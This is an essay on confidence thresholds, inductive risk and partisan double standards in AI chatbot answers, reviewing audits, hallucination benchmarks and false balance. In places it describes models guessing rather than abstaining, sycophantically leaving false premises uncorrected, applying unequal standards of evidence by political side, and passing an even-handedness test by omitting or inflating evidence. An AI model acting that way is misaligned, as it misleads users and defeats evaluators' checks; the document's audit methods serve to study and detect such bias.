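The outcome of this exchange hardly matters for an AI chatbot, because a chatbot is in the advisory role where Norton agrees that value judgements arise. Norton's narrow scientist reports on evidence without regard to who is listening, but a chatbot always answers someone, often a person deciding whether to take a pill or sign a lease.

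### What survives for a chatbot

A chatbot can follow Jeffrey's advice more easily than a textbook can. It can give a probability or a range and say what would change the estimate. It can also ask whether the vaccine is for a child or a monkey, which Jeffrey's scientist couldn't do. If the user explains the stakes, the chatbot can apply the user's own threshold instead of a general one.

An AI model that assigns a claim a probability of 0.8 still has to choose how to word it. "Probably", "very likely" and "the evidence suggests" all fit, but readers will take different levels of confidence from them. Giving the number avoids that problem, but few people want a percentage attached to every sentence, and the model may not have a well-calibrated one to give. Each unqualified sentence in an answer therefore reflects a decision that the claim was certain enough to state without a qualification.

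A chatbot also has to choose which studies and doubts to mention, because it can't fit them all. The *Washington Post* audit's limit of 30 words left room for hardly any. We can treat mentioning a doubt like stating a claim. Suppose a doubt has probability *q* of being correct, omitting it if it is correct would do harm *H*, and mentioning it would do harm *c* by taking up space and distracting the reader. The chatbot should mention the doubt when *qH* > *c*. For example, suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a painkiller will react dangerously with a user's other medicine, and the same chance that a historian has misdated a minor battle. If *c* is 1 and *H* is 10,000 for the reaction, *qH* is 10 and the chatbot should mention it. If *H* is 5 for the wrong date, *qH* is 0.005 and the chatbot can leave that doubt out. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, so the difference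 comes entirely from a judgement about harm.

The developer may not have made that judgement deliberately. Human raters who reward confident answers may lower a model's threshold, and training the model to be careful about medicine may raise it. Betz observes that a scientist who settled an uncertain choice by rolling a die wouldn't obviously be expressing a moral view, and a threshold that emerges by accident in training may not reflect one either. The threshold will still lead to more of one kind of mistake than the other, and a developer that can foresee this has some responsibility for the imbalance even if it didn't choose it.

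A chatbot also passes on judgements made in its sources. If it accurately reports the 1990 tumour counts, it is repeating the result of a vote among seven pathologists. It can reduce the problem by saying that experts have read the slides differently, but only if that disagreement appears in its sources and it finds the point worth including.

These conclusions are much weaker than the claim that all factual answers are political. Thresholds make no practical difference when the evidence is overwhelming. At a probability of 0.999, an answerer would hold back only if it thought a wrong assertion was at least 999 times as bad as a wrong silence. Douglas agrees that there is little point in weighing the consequences when there is almost no chance of being wrong. The two answerers with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 would both assert any claim with a probability above 0.9, and neither would flatly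 assert one below 0.5. They differ only on claims in between, and much of that difference disappears if they state their probabilities.

The argument also doesn't make truth or evidence depend on anyone's values. The herbal remedy is either safe with the blood-pressure drug or it isn't, and both answerers gave the same 0.8 probability that it is. Even a chatbot that tracked the evidence perfectly would still need a rule for when to drop the word "probably".

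The values involved needn't be political either. A socialist and a libertarian may agree that falsely calling a drug safe is nine times as bad as falsely doubting it, and two members of the same party may disagree. Party politics matters when people on different sides disagree about how bad a mistake would be, as they may when weighing the costs of regulating dioxin, or when an answerer demands more evidence for one side's claims although mistakes about either side's claims would be equally harmful. Rudner's argument doesn't support the last practice, because it justifies demanding more evidence only where a mistake would do more harm.

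## Double standards of evidence in AI answers

A chatbot applies a double standard if it demands more evidence for a claim that favours one political side than for a claim that favours another, when the claims are alike in every other relevant way. Auditors can detect this only by comparing many answers, and counting how often the model writes "probably" is not enough.

### Where a threshold affects an answer

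Suppose a model assigns a 75% probability to each of two claims about a city: that a higher minimum wage reduced poverty, and that new charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) raised test scores. The model can state either claim flatly, hedge it, call it disputed or decline to discuss it. If a user asks "Why did the charter schools fail?", the model can also correct the premise.

Calling a claim disputed is a factual statement about what researchers think. Suppose one in five researchers doubts a finding about charter schools, and the same share doubts a finding on another topic. If a model mentions the doubters only for the charter school finding, neither answer contains a false statement, but the model applies different standards to the two findings.

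Refusals are easy to overlook because they contain no claim to check. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions whose true answers suit the left and 60 of 100 whose true answers suit the right, and refuses the rest. If 90% of its answers in each group are correct, an audit that leaves out refusals will report equal accuracy, although users get 81 correct answers that suit the left and 54 that suit the right.

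A sycophantic model may avoid correcting a false premise, because that means contradicting a user who didn't ask whether the premise was true. It might answer "Did the charter schools fail?" with a clear no, but still offer reasons when someone asks why they failed. If it corrects one side's false premises more often than the other's, an audit of only direct questions won't detect the difference.

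### Penalties for wrong answers

Most AI benchmarks reveal little about a model's threshold because they give it no reason to admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than not answering. In a later version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they argue that such tests inadvertently reward unwarranted guessing.

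Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − *t*) leaves *p* − *t*, so answering scores above zero on average only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3.) The expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model that is 80% sure and −0.2 points for one that is 70% sure. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. The penalty plays the same role as the ratio of harms in the inductive-risk argument's threshold formula.

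Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect the harm it might do, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They would rather announce a somewhat arbitrary target than keep it hidden. Testers could then compare a model's accuracy and error rates at several targets to see whether it adjusts. A political audit could use this method, putting the same questions to a model at targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. If the model stopped answering questions that suit the right at 75% but kept answering equally hard ones that suit the left until 90%, it would be using different thresholds for the two sides.

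Such an audit requires a model that can follow a confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier training method failed to make models behave differently at different targets, and proposes another that teaches a model to decide whether to answer or abstain based on the target. If developers can train this behaviour directly, they can choose the threshold themselves instead of leaving it to what raters happened to reward.

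### How often leading models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how readily they answer when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, using hard factual questions on subjects such as law, medicine and software. The instructions tell each model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is in effect a guessing rate. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get fully right, which also include those where it abstained or gave a partly correct answer.

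In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. At these rates, if Astra and Argon each failed to get 600 questions fully right, Astra would give 354 wrong answers and Argon 24.

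A model's knowledge doesn't determine its guessing rate. In the first round of the test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their guessing rates were 81% and 64%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

Refusing to guess is not enough to make a model useful, though. Jackson and colleagues also calculate an overall score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. A model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36 in the first round.

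A model can have a high guessing rate because its threshold for answering is low or because it is overconfident. A model that is 95% sure of answers that are right half the time will guess often even if its threshold is strict. The questions also aren't political, so the rates can't show whether a model guesses more readily for one side. The rates still matter when comparing chatbots, because a model that often abstains may look more neutral than one that guesses, even if both would lean the same way when they answer.

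### Separating knowledge from readiness to agree

An auditor looking for a double standard has to distinguish a model that knows less about one side's claims from one that demands more evidence for them. Psychologists face the same problem with people and often use signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s. A radar operator may report nearly every real aircraft because of good eyesight, or because the operator reports every flicker on the screen. To tell which, researchers need both the share of real aircraft the operator reported and the share of harmless flickers the operator mistook for aircraft.

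For an audit, let *H* be the share of true claims that a model accepts and *F* the share of false claims that it accepts. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.2) is −0.84. The theory defines two quantities:

- Sensitivity, the ability to tell true claims from false ones: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
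- The criterion, which measures how reluctant the model is to say "true": *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A criterion of zero means that the model favours neither answer. A negative criterion means that it more readily answers "true", and a positive one means that it more readily answers "false".

Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 true and 100 false claims that favour the left, and the same numbers that favour the right, with these results:

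| | Claims that favour the left | Claims that favour the right |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 90% | 80% |
| False claims accepted | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| *d*′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Criterion | −0.22 | +0.22 |

An accuracy audit would find no difference between the sides, and the model is equally good at telling true claims from false ones on both. But it accepts 110 of the left's claims and only 90 of the right's. Its mistakes about the left's claims are mostly false claims it accepts, while its mistakes about the right's are mostly true claims it rejects.

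If true and false claims are equally common and the theory's usual assumptions hold, a criterion of *c* means that the model accepts a claim when the odds that it is true exceed *e* to the power *d*′ × *c*. This threshold is about 0.63 for left-favouring claims and 1.6 for right-favouring ones, so the model accepts a left-favouring claim once it is 39% likely to be true, but a right-favouring claim only once it is 61% likely.

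The gap may not reflect a political preference. If the model had learned that 61% of left-favouring claims and 39% of right-favouring ones are true, it would make the fewest mistakes by using these criteria. It would then be treating a claim's political side as evidence, which may be objectionable for other reasons. An auditor can reduce this problem by telling the model that half the claims on each side are true.

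In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (2022), Cédric Batailler, Bertram Gawronski and two colleagues applied signal detection to earlier experiments in which people judged whether news headlines were real. People were more likely to call a headline real when it suited their political side, whether or not it was real. A study that reported only overall accuracy could have missed this.

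Gawronski, Nyx Ng and Dillon Luke then ran four experiments with 2,423 participants, described in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation* (2023). Participants could tell true from false information fairly well, but had a much lower threshold for accepting information that suited their politics. The size of this partisan gap was unrelated to how well they could tell true from false. This may not hold for AI models, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a better-informed model will be more even-handed.

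### False premises about German parties

A German study made a similar separation for false premises, which a chatbot should correct. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) took its facts from the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice tool from Germany's Federal Agency for Political Education. Before the 2024 European election, parties told the agency whether they agreed with each of 38 statements. The researchers wrote 882 questions that each assumed something false about a party's position. For instance, they asked whether voters resented that the far-right AfD opposed permanent border controls between EU states, when the AfD supports them.

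Three models each answered every question three times, and annotators recorded whether each answer rejected the false premise, accepted it or left the matter unclear. OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 38% of the false premises and accepted 41%. It rejected 60.5% of those about the AfD, compared with 39.9% for the left-wing Die Linke, 26.1% for the centre-right CDU/CSU and 26.0% for the centre-left SPD.

To check whether GPT-4o knew the AfD's positions better, the researchers asked it directly about each position, three times in a form whose correct answer was yes and three times in a form whose correct answer was no. GPT-4o was right 90% of the time when the answer was yes but only 64% when it was no, so its tendency to agree affected this measure of knowledge too.

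Lachenmaier and colleagues classed GPT-4o's knowledge as weak if it got two or three of the six direct answers right, which is about what guessing would achieve. Among questions where its knowledge was weak, it rejected the false premise on all three attempts for 25% of those about the AfD, 8% of those about the CDU/CSU and none of those about the other two parties. This looks like a lower threshold for correcting claims about the AfD, but the percentages imply that only 24 of the weak-knowledge questions were about that party. The researchers wrote six versions of each false claim, so the 24 questions cover just four of the AfD's positions, and the six that make up the 25% could all concern the same position.

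GPT-4o rejected the false premise on all three attempts for 44% of the AfD questions and 17% of the CDU/CSU ones, a gap of 27 percentage points. Differences in the model's knowledge explain much of this gap. The study's breakdown implies that GPT-4o got all six direct answers right for 69% of the AfD questions and 26% of the CDU/CSU ones. If the model had the same mix of strong, moderate and weak knowledge for both parties' questions, the gap would shrink to about 11 points.

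It is also unclear whom the remaining gap would help, because a chatbot that corrects a false statement about the AfD's border policy gives the party's supporters an accurate account of what they voted for. Lachenmaier and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4o was biased against the AfD or imitating people's tendency to challenge statements about controversial subjects. The second explanation fits the higher rejection rate for Die Linke, which is politically opposite to the AfD.

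### Swapping the result of a study

An auditor can also look for a double standard by reversing the political direction of a study's finding and keeping the rest of the study the same. The auditor might invent a study, with a sample and a method, that finds employment fell after a minimum-wage rise, and then write a second version that is identical except that employment rose. The auditor then shows the model each version in a separate conversation and asks how sound the study is.

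In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. The researchers varied which method went with which finding. Both groups tended to think the study that agreed with them was better conducted, whichever method it used.

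Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand object to this kind of test in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). Reversing a result changes both its political direction and how well it fits what the reader already believed. Readers can have good reason to distrust a surprising result. When physicists reported in 2011 that neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light, most of their colleagues suspected an error, and the team later found a badly connected cable.

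The objection applies to AI models too, because they acquire expectations from their training text. Suppose a model initially assigns an 80% probability to the wage rise having cut employment, and a 70% probability to any given study being sound. Sound studies get the direction of the effect right 90% of the time, and flawed ones get it right half the time. By Bayes' theorem, if the study finds that employment fell, the model should raise the probability that the study is sound to 78%. If the same study finds that employment rose, the model should lower it to 55%. The model can therefore rate the same method very differently depending on the result, without making a mistake or showing a political preference.

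Auditors can avoid part of this problem by asking the model for the probability of the claim before and after it reads the study, instead of asking for a rating. They then convert both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and measure the change. Under Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting probability. That amount depends only on how much more likely the finding would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

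In the example, the study has a 78% chance of finding a fall in employment if employment really fell and a 22% chance if it rose. (The match with the 78% above is a coincidence.) The finding should therefore move the log-odds by ln(0.78/0.22), or 1.27, and the opposite finding should move them equally far in the other direction. The model's probability rises from 80% to 93% in one case and drops to 53% in the other. An auditor who compared percentage points would see changes of 13 and 27 points and might wrongly accuse the model of a double standard.

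This remedy is only partial, because a model may have reasons to trust one kind of finding less. Suppose flawed studies find a fall in employment 80% of the time, perhaps because journals prefer to publish that result. A finding that employment fell should then move the log-odds by only 1.03, while a finding that it rose should move them by 1.67. An auditor who sees unequal changes would have to check whether the model's belief about flawed studies is justified. Rounding is also a problem near certainty, where going from 98% to 99% changes the log-odds about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

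Models are easier to test this way than people. An auditor can show both versions to the same model hundreds of times in fresh conversations, whereas a person who has read one version will remember it. The study should be invented, since a model may recognise a famous study and detect that the result is wrong.

### Judging whether an argument is valid

An argument is formally valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so prior beliefs shouldn't affect judgments of validity. "All cats can fly, and Tom is a cat, so Tom can fly" is valid even though cats can't fly. So if a model judges validity differently when the conclusion favours the other party, its expectations about politics can't justify the difference.

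Gubelmann and Karray (2025) built a test on this principle in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*. In one argument, the premise is that every Republican politician is superior to every Democratic one, and the conclusion is that the Republican Nikki Haley is a better politician than the Democrat Kamala Harris. Swapping the names and parties gives a left-leaning argument with the same logic. Replacing "superior" with "taller" in the premise makes either version invalid. The test also included less formal arguments, such as one for preferring Haley because her party is more competent on the issues that matter most to the speaker. Variations in wording and instructions brought the total to 3,216 English prompts.

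For each side, Gubelmann and Karray took the number of invalid arguments a model accepted and subtracted the number of valid ones it rejected. They then subtracted the left's figure from the right's and divided by the number of arguments on each side, so a negative score means the model favours the left. Like the criterion in signal detection, this measures how readily a model accepts arguments. The model in the signal detection example would score (10 − 20) − (20 − 10) = −20, divided by 200, or −10%.

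Of the 16 configurations tested, 11 showed a statistically significant lean to the left in English. Several configurations were the same model at different numerical precision, and counted by model, seven of ten leaned left. GPT-4o showed no significant lean and made the fewest mistakes. The average score was −6% with no worked examples in the prompt, −3% with eight and −4% with 32. Adding the irrelevant sentence "the sun rises every day" to an argument affected the models' judgements more than the argument's politics did.

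The statistical evidence is weaker than the count of 11 suggests. The significance test treated about 9,600 answers per configuration as independent, although most came from three runs of the same prompts, which were variations on a few arguments. The researchers also found no clear lean when they tested in German with Swiss parties. Because that test changed both the language and the country, we can't tell which made the difference.

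A control experiment replaced the politicians with chess and poker players. With no worked examples, the models favoured chess players by 7%, about as much as they favoured Democrats. With 32 examples, the preference for chess players almost disappeared, but the preference for Democrats remained. So the party an argument favoured did slightly affect whether the models accepted it, but some of that effect may come from a general tendency to side with whichever group the training text describes more favourably.

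### The defence from unequal harms

A developer whose chatbot applies a higher standard of evidence to the right's claims could reply that mistakes about those claims do more harm. People who are wrongly told that a vaccine is dangerous may skip it and fall ill. Wrongly telling them that a tariff raised the price of washing machines probably does less damage. If so, the argument from inductive risk supports unequal thresholds in principle.

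To defend the gap this way, the developer has to justify its size as well as its direction. In the signal detection example, the thresholds were 39% for the left's claims and 61% for the right's. By the threshold formula, these imply that a wrong acceptance is 0.63 times as bad as a wrong rejection for the left's claims, but 1.6 times as bad for the right's. The developer would have to show that the second ratio should be about 2.5 times the first. That case would have to include the harm of wrongly rejecting claims, since a chatbot that dismisses a true report of a vaccine's side effect can hurt people too.

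An auditor can test the defence by varying harm and political side separately. A false claim that suits the left can be dangerous, such as "this city can halve its police patrols without more violent crime". So can one that suits the right, such as "truck drivers can work longer shifts without more crashes". Claims about which party's nineteenth-century presidents vetoed more bills are unlikely to hurt anyone. With invented thresholds, the two explanations predict different patterns:

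| Kind of claim | If harm sets the threshold | If political side sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous if false, suits the left | 90% | 60% |
| Dangerous if false, suits the right | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless if false, suits the left | 60% | 60% |
| Harmless if false, suits the right | 60% | 90% |

A model's average threshold can differ between left-wing and right-wing claims even when it treats equally dangerous claims alike. Suppose the threshold depends only on harm, and is 90% for dangerous claims and 60% for the rest. If a list contains 100 claims from each side, and 80 of the right's and 20 of the left's are dangerous, the average threshold will be 84% for the right and 66% for the left. The auditor therefore has to compare claims of similar harm, and should have people rate the harm before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise a developer could see that its model had treated a claim strictly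 and only then call the claim dangerous.

The harm a claim could do isn't evidence that it is false, so the model's stated probabilities provide another test. If a model gives two equally well-supported claims the same probability but adds more caveats to the dangerous one, harm may explain the extra caveats. If it instead gives the right's claim a lower probability, the developer needs another explanation, such as a justified difference in prior beliefs.

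The auditor can also vary the stakes, for example by having one user say the question is for a pub quiz and another say they are about to make a medical decision. A threshold based on harm should be lower for the quiz. If the model is just as strict with the right's claims in both cases, while stating the left's equally well-supported claims without caveats, the unequal-harms defence becomes much less plausible. If it is equally strict with both sides' claims in both cases, it may be ignoring the context.

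The cleanest comparison changes only the political party and keeps the possible harm the same. An auditor could invent a drug that Republican politicians promote in one version and Democratic politicians promote in the other, with the same trial results, so that a wrong answer would hurt the same patients either way. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand would point out that the politicians' support may affect how credible the drug seems, so the auditor should again ask for the model's probability that the drug works. If the probabilities match and the model still adds more warnings to the Republicans' drug, neither prior beliefs nor harm to patients can explain the difference.

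The existing studies offer only limited support for this defence. Lachenmaier and colleagues didn't vary how much harm a false premise could do, so a developer could still argue that mistakes about a far-right party matter more. That case is hard to make for the validity test, because wrongly approving a bad argument for Haley isn't obviously more harmful than wrongly approving the same argument for Harris.

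## Equal treatment of both sides and false balance

AI companies often define political neutrality as equal treatment of opposing sides. This can mean equal effort, where a model argues for either side equally well when asked; equal space, where an answer gives each view the same amount of space; or equal approval, where people on both sides are equally happy with the answer. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a model that writes equally good one-sided speeches for both sides makes an equal effort, but none of those speeches gives both sides equal space.

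Equal effort is appropriate when a user asks for advocacy, such as a speech for or against a wealth tax. It can even be appropriate for a false claim, as long as the model doesn't invent evidence. A debating coach, for example, may want the best possible case for a flat earth. Equal space is appropriate for evaluative claims, and for factual claims on which the evidence is fairly even. For a mixed claim such as "poverty rose", a model can give equal space to rival poverty lines without giving any to a wrong figure. Equal approval from both sides is also a suitable test for disputes about values. It is a good way to check that a model has described a view as its supporters would, but it can't show that the view is true.

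On a factual question, equal space becomes false balance when the evidence clearly favours one answer and the presentation suggests otherwise.

### Anthropic's test of equal effort

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a paired-request audit called Paired Prompts. One pair concerns the Democrats' and the Republicans' healthcare policies. The test has 1,350 pairs, which combine 150 topics, mostly from US politics, with nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and summaries of research.

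A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers on even-handedness (whether the two answers in a pair are equally helpful), opposing perspectives (how much an answer acknowledges counterarguments) and refusals. For even-handedness, according to Anthropic's technical report *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader chooses between answer A being better, answer B being better and the two being similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader gives the last option a probability of at least 50%.

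In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. The comparison is rough because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it found that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

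The headline score also doesn't show which side, if any, a model favors. Sonnet 4.5 failed about 81 pairs, and it would have scored 94% whether the left got the better answer in all 81 or in only half.

Since Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 to grade its own models, it checked the grades against those of other graders. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while people doing a similar task agreed only 85% of the time. These percentages are high partly because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.55 for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

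Anthropic looked into the disagreements, which were largest for Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer contained little more than a statement that the issue was complex, and some in which both answers were helpful but one had better arguments and evidence. Claude graded these pairs as failing. So the graders had the same written instructions but differed over how much unequal evidence should count against a pair.

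The 2025 scores are now largely outdated. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. That would cut the number of failed pairs from about 69 to about 23. The gains came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to convince the user of something. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

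Outside researchers have also used the dataset. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's own test, and Grok 4.3's lower score could come from the newer model, a different set-up or both.

### OpenAI's test of single answers

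A month before Anthropic, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had introduced a test with about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, the liberal extreme asks why "we" fund "racist border militarization", and the conservative extreme says that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, grades each response from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five axes:

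- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the user's slant.
- Personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for only one.
- Political refusals: declining to answer without a good reason.

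This comes closer to a test of equal space, because the grader scores each answer separately instead of comparing it with the answer to an opposing request. OpenAI gave worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI has since released several generations of models.

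OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. The figure is hard to interpret because most requests aren't about politics. If one response in a thousand were political, nearly 10% of the political responses could be biased and the estimate would still be correct. The test also left out web search, which strongly affected the answers about candidates in Convovo's study.

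### Deciding what is settled

Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to present multiple sides of some questions, but not all. Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and OpenAI's rule against one-sided coverage applies where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Both rules are sensible, but an evaluator has to decide which questions the rules cover before scoring an answer. For factual questions, that decision requires a threshold of evidence.

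Suppose 90% of economists who study a question accept a finding, and a model's answer reports only that finding. A grader who treats a finding as settled once 85% of experts accept it will approve of the answer, while a grader who requires 95% will mark it down as one-sided, even though the model and its answer are the same.

The threshold can also hide a double standard. Suppose a grader sets it at 85% for findings that suit the left and 95% for findings that suit the right, and each side has a finding at 90%. A model that states the left's finding flatly and hedges the right's will get full marks, while an even-handed model that states both flatly will lose marks. This is a particular risk when the grader and the tested model come from the same company, because they may have learned the same double standard. Checking with another company's model helps only if that model doesn't share it.

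A viewpoint may be illegitimate because the evidence refutes it, as with the claim that vaccines contain microchips, or because nearly everyone finds it morally repugnant, as with a defence of slavery. A grader who doesn't separate these reasons can exclude an unpopular value judgement as though it were a factual error.

### Equal evidence when the evidence is unequal

Anthropic's even-handedness measure checks for similar "strength of evidence" in the two answers. This is reasonable when the user wants advocacy and both sides have a decent case. But the test also includes requests of the form "what research backs up the position that…", and the measure works badly for these when good research mostly supports one position.

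Suppose 20 good studies find that a needle-exchange programme reduced HIV infections, and two weak ones find that it didn't. One user asks a model for evidence that the programme worked, and another asks for evidence that it didn't. An honest model will give the first user a long list of good studies and the second user two studies with a warning. A grader asked which answer is more helpful will probably choose the long list, so the pair fails the test of equal treatment. The model could pass by leaving out most of the 20 studies or by making the two weak ones sound better than they are. Anthropic's criteria for explanations also include accuracy, but a grader who sees only the two answers may not know what each left out.

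Suppose the evidence is lopsided on 15 of the 150 topics, and only two of the nine kinds of task ask for evidence. That would affect 30 pairs, or 2.2% of the total, so a model that reported the evidence honestly could score at most 97.8%. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%. This doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 distorted anything, because the figure of 15 is invented and many of the topics, such as abortion, are largely about values. But above some point a higher score on this test is a bad sign, and we can't find that point without counting the pairs where the evidence is lopsided.

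A better instruction would be to check whether each answer gives the best available evidence for its side and is honest about its weaknesses. Both lists of studies would then pass. However, the grader would have to know the research, and such graders are harder to find than ones who only compare two texts.

### False balance in the news and its effects

Newspapers had the same problem with climate change. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading US newspapers, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. In a sample of 636 articles, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it, even though scientists at the time generally agreed that humans were contributing. Boykoff and Boykoff blame the journalistic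 norm of balance, under which a reporter who quotes one side is supposed to quote the other.

They also looked at coverage of what to do about warming. According to ScienceBlog, they classed 78% of the articles as balanced because these presented courses of action ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers had a false-balance problem in reporting the science, but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. That objection seems right to me, so I count only the 53%, not the 78%, as good evidence of false balance. Whether governments should force companies to cut emissions depends partly on values, so presenting several answers isn't false balance, even if most climate scientists prefer one of them.

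That study examined articles, but Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how false balance affects readers. All participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read comments from two experts who disagreed with each other. Those who read the comments were worse at telling issues on which the panel largely agreed from issues on which it was divided. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, they were about one-third less likely to believe that the experts had reached a consensus.

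Koehler measured what people think experts believe, not what they believe themselves. Still, the result counts against "weight of evidence" reporting, a popular remedy in which the BBC and some other news organisations present conflicting views and then say where most expert opinion lies. In *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, from the University of Waterloo, Koehler calls this remedy imperfect.

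Later experiments were more encouraging. Imundo and David Rapp (2021) found that reading a climate contrarian's view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view was also presented and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But a statement emphasising the broad scientific consensus reduced the weight people gave to the contrarian, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*. This remedy may have worked better than Koehler's because it stated the conclusion in words, while Koehler's participants had to draw their own from a tally. The topics also differed, and people had probably heard about the climate consensus before.

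This suggests that a chatbot takes a risk when it answers a factual question with a paragraph for each side followed by a percentage. It would be safer to say plainly which answer the evidence supports and then explain why some people disagree. None of these experiments used a chatbot, though, and a reader who can ask which side is right may be harder to mislead than a newspaper reader.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

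Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral, because neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, the political centre is a position like any other, and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that a model learns from people's biased text and ratings, and that its answers vary at random, so it could be neutral on average and still biased in a particular reply.

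These arguments show that a model can't be neutral in every sense at once, but an auditor can still check whether it wrote equally good speeches for two parties. Fisher and colleagues largely agree. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight techniques for approximating it. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole model and one to all the models in use. Fisher and colleagues compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, but not on accuracy, which raises the question of how each technique would handle a claim that is popular but false.

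| Technique | What it involves | Could a popular falsehood pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | No, but the user doesn't learn the truth |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer | Not directly, but the falsehood stays uncorrected |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Yes, if being popular makes a view reasonable |
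| Output transparency | The model labels the slant of its answer | Yes, under a label about slant |
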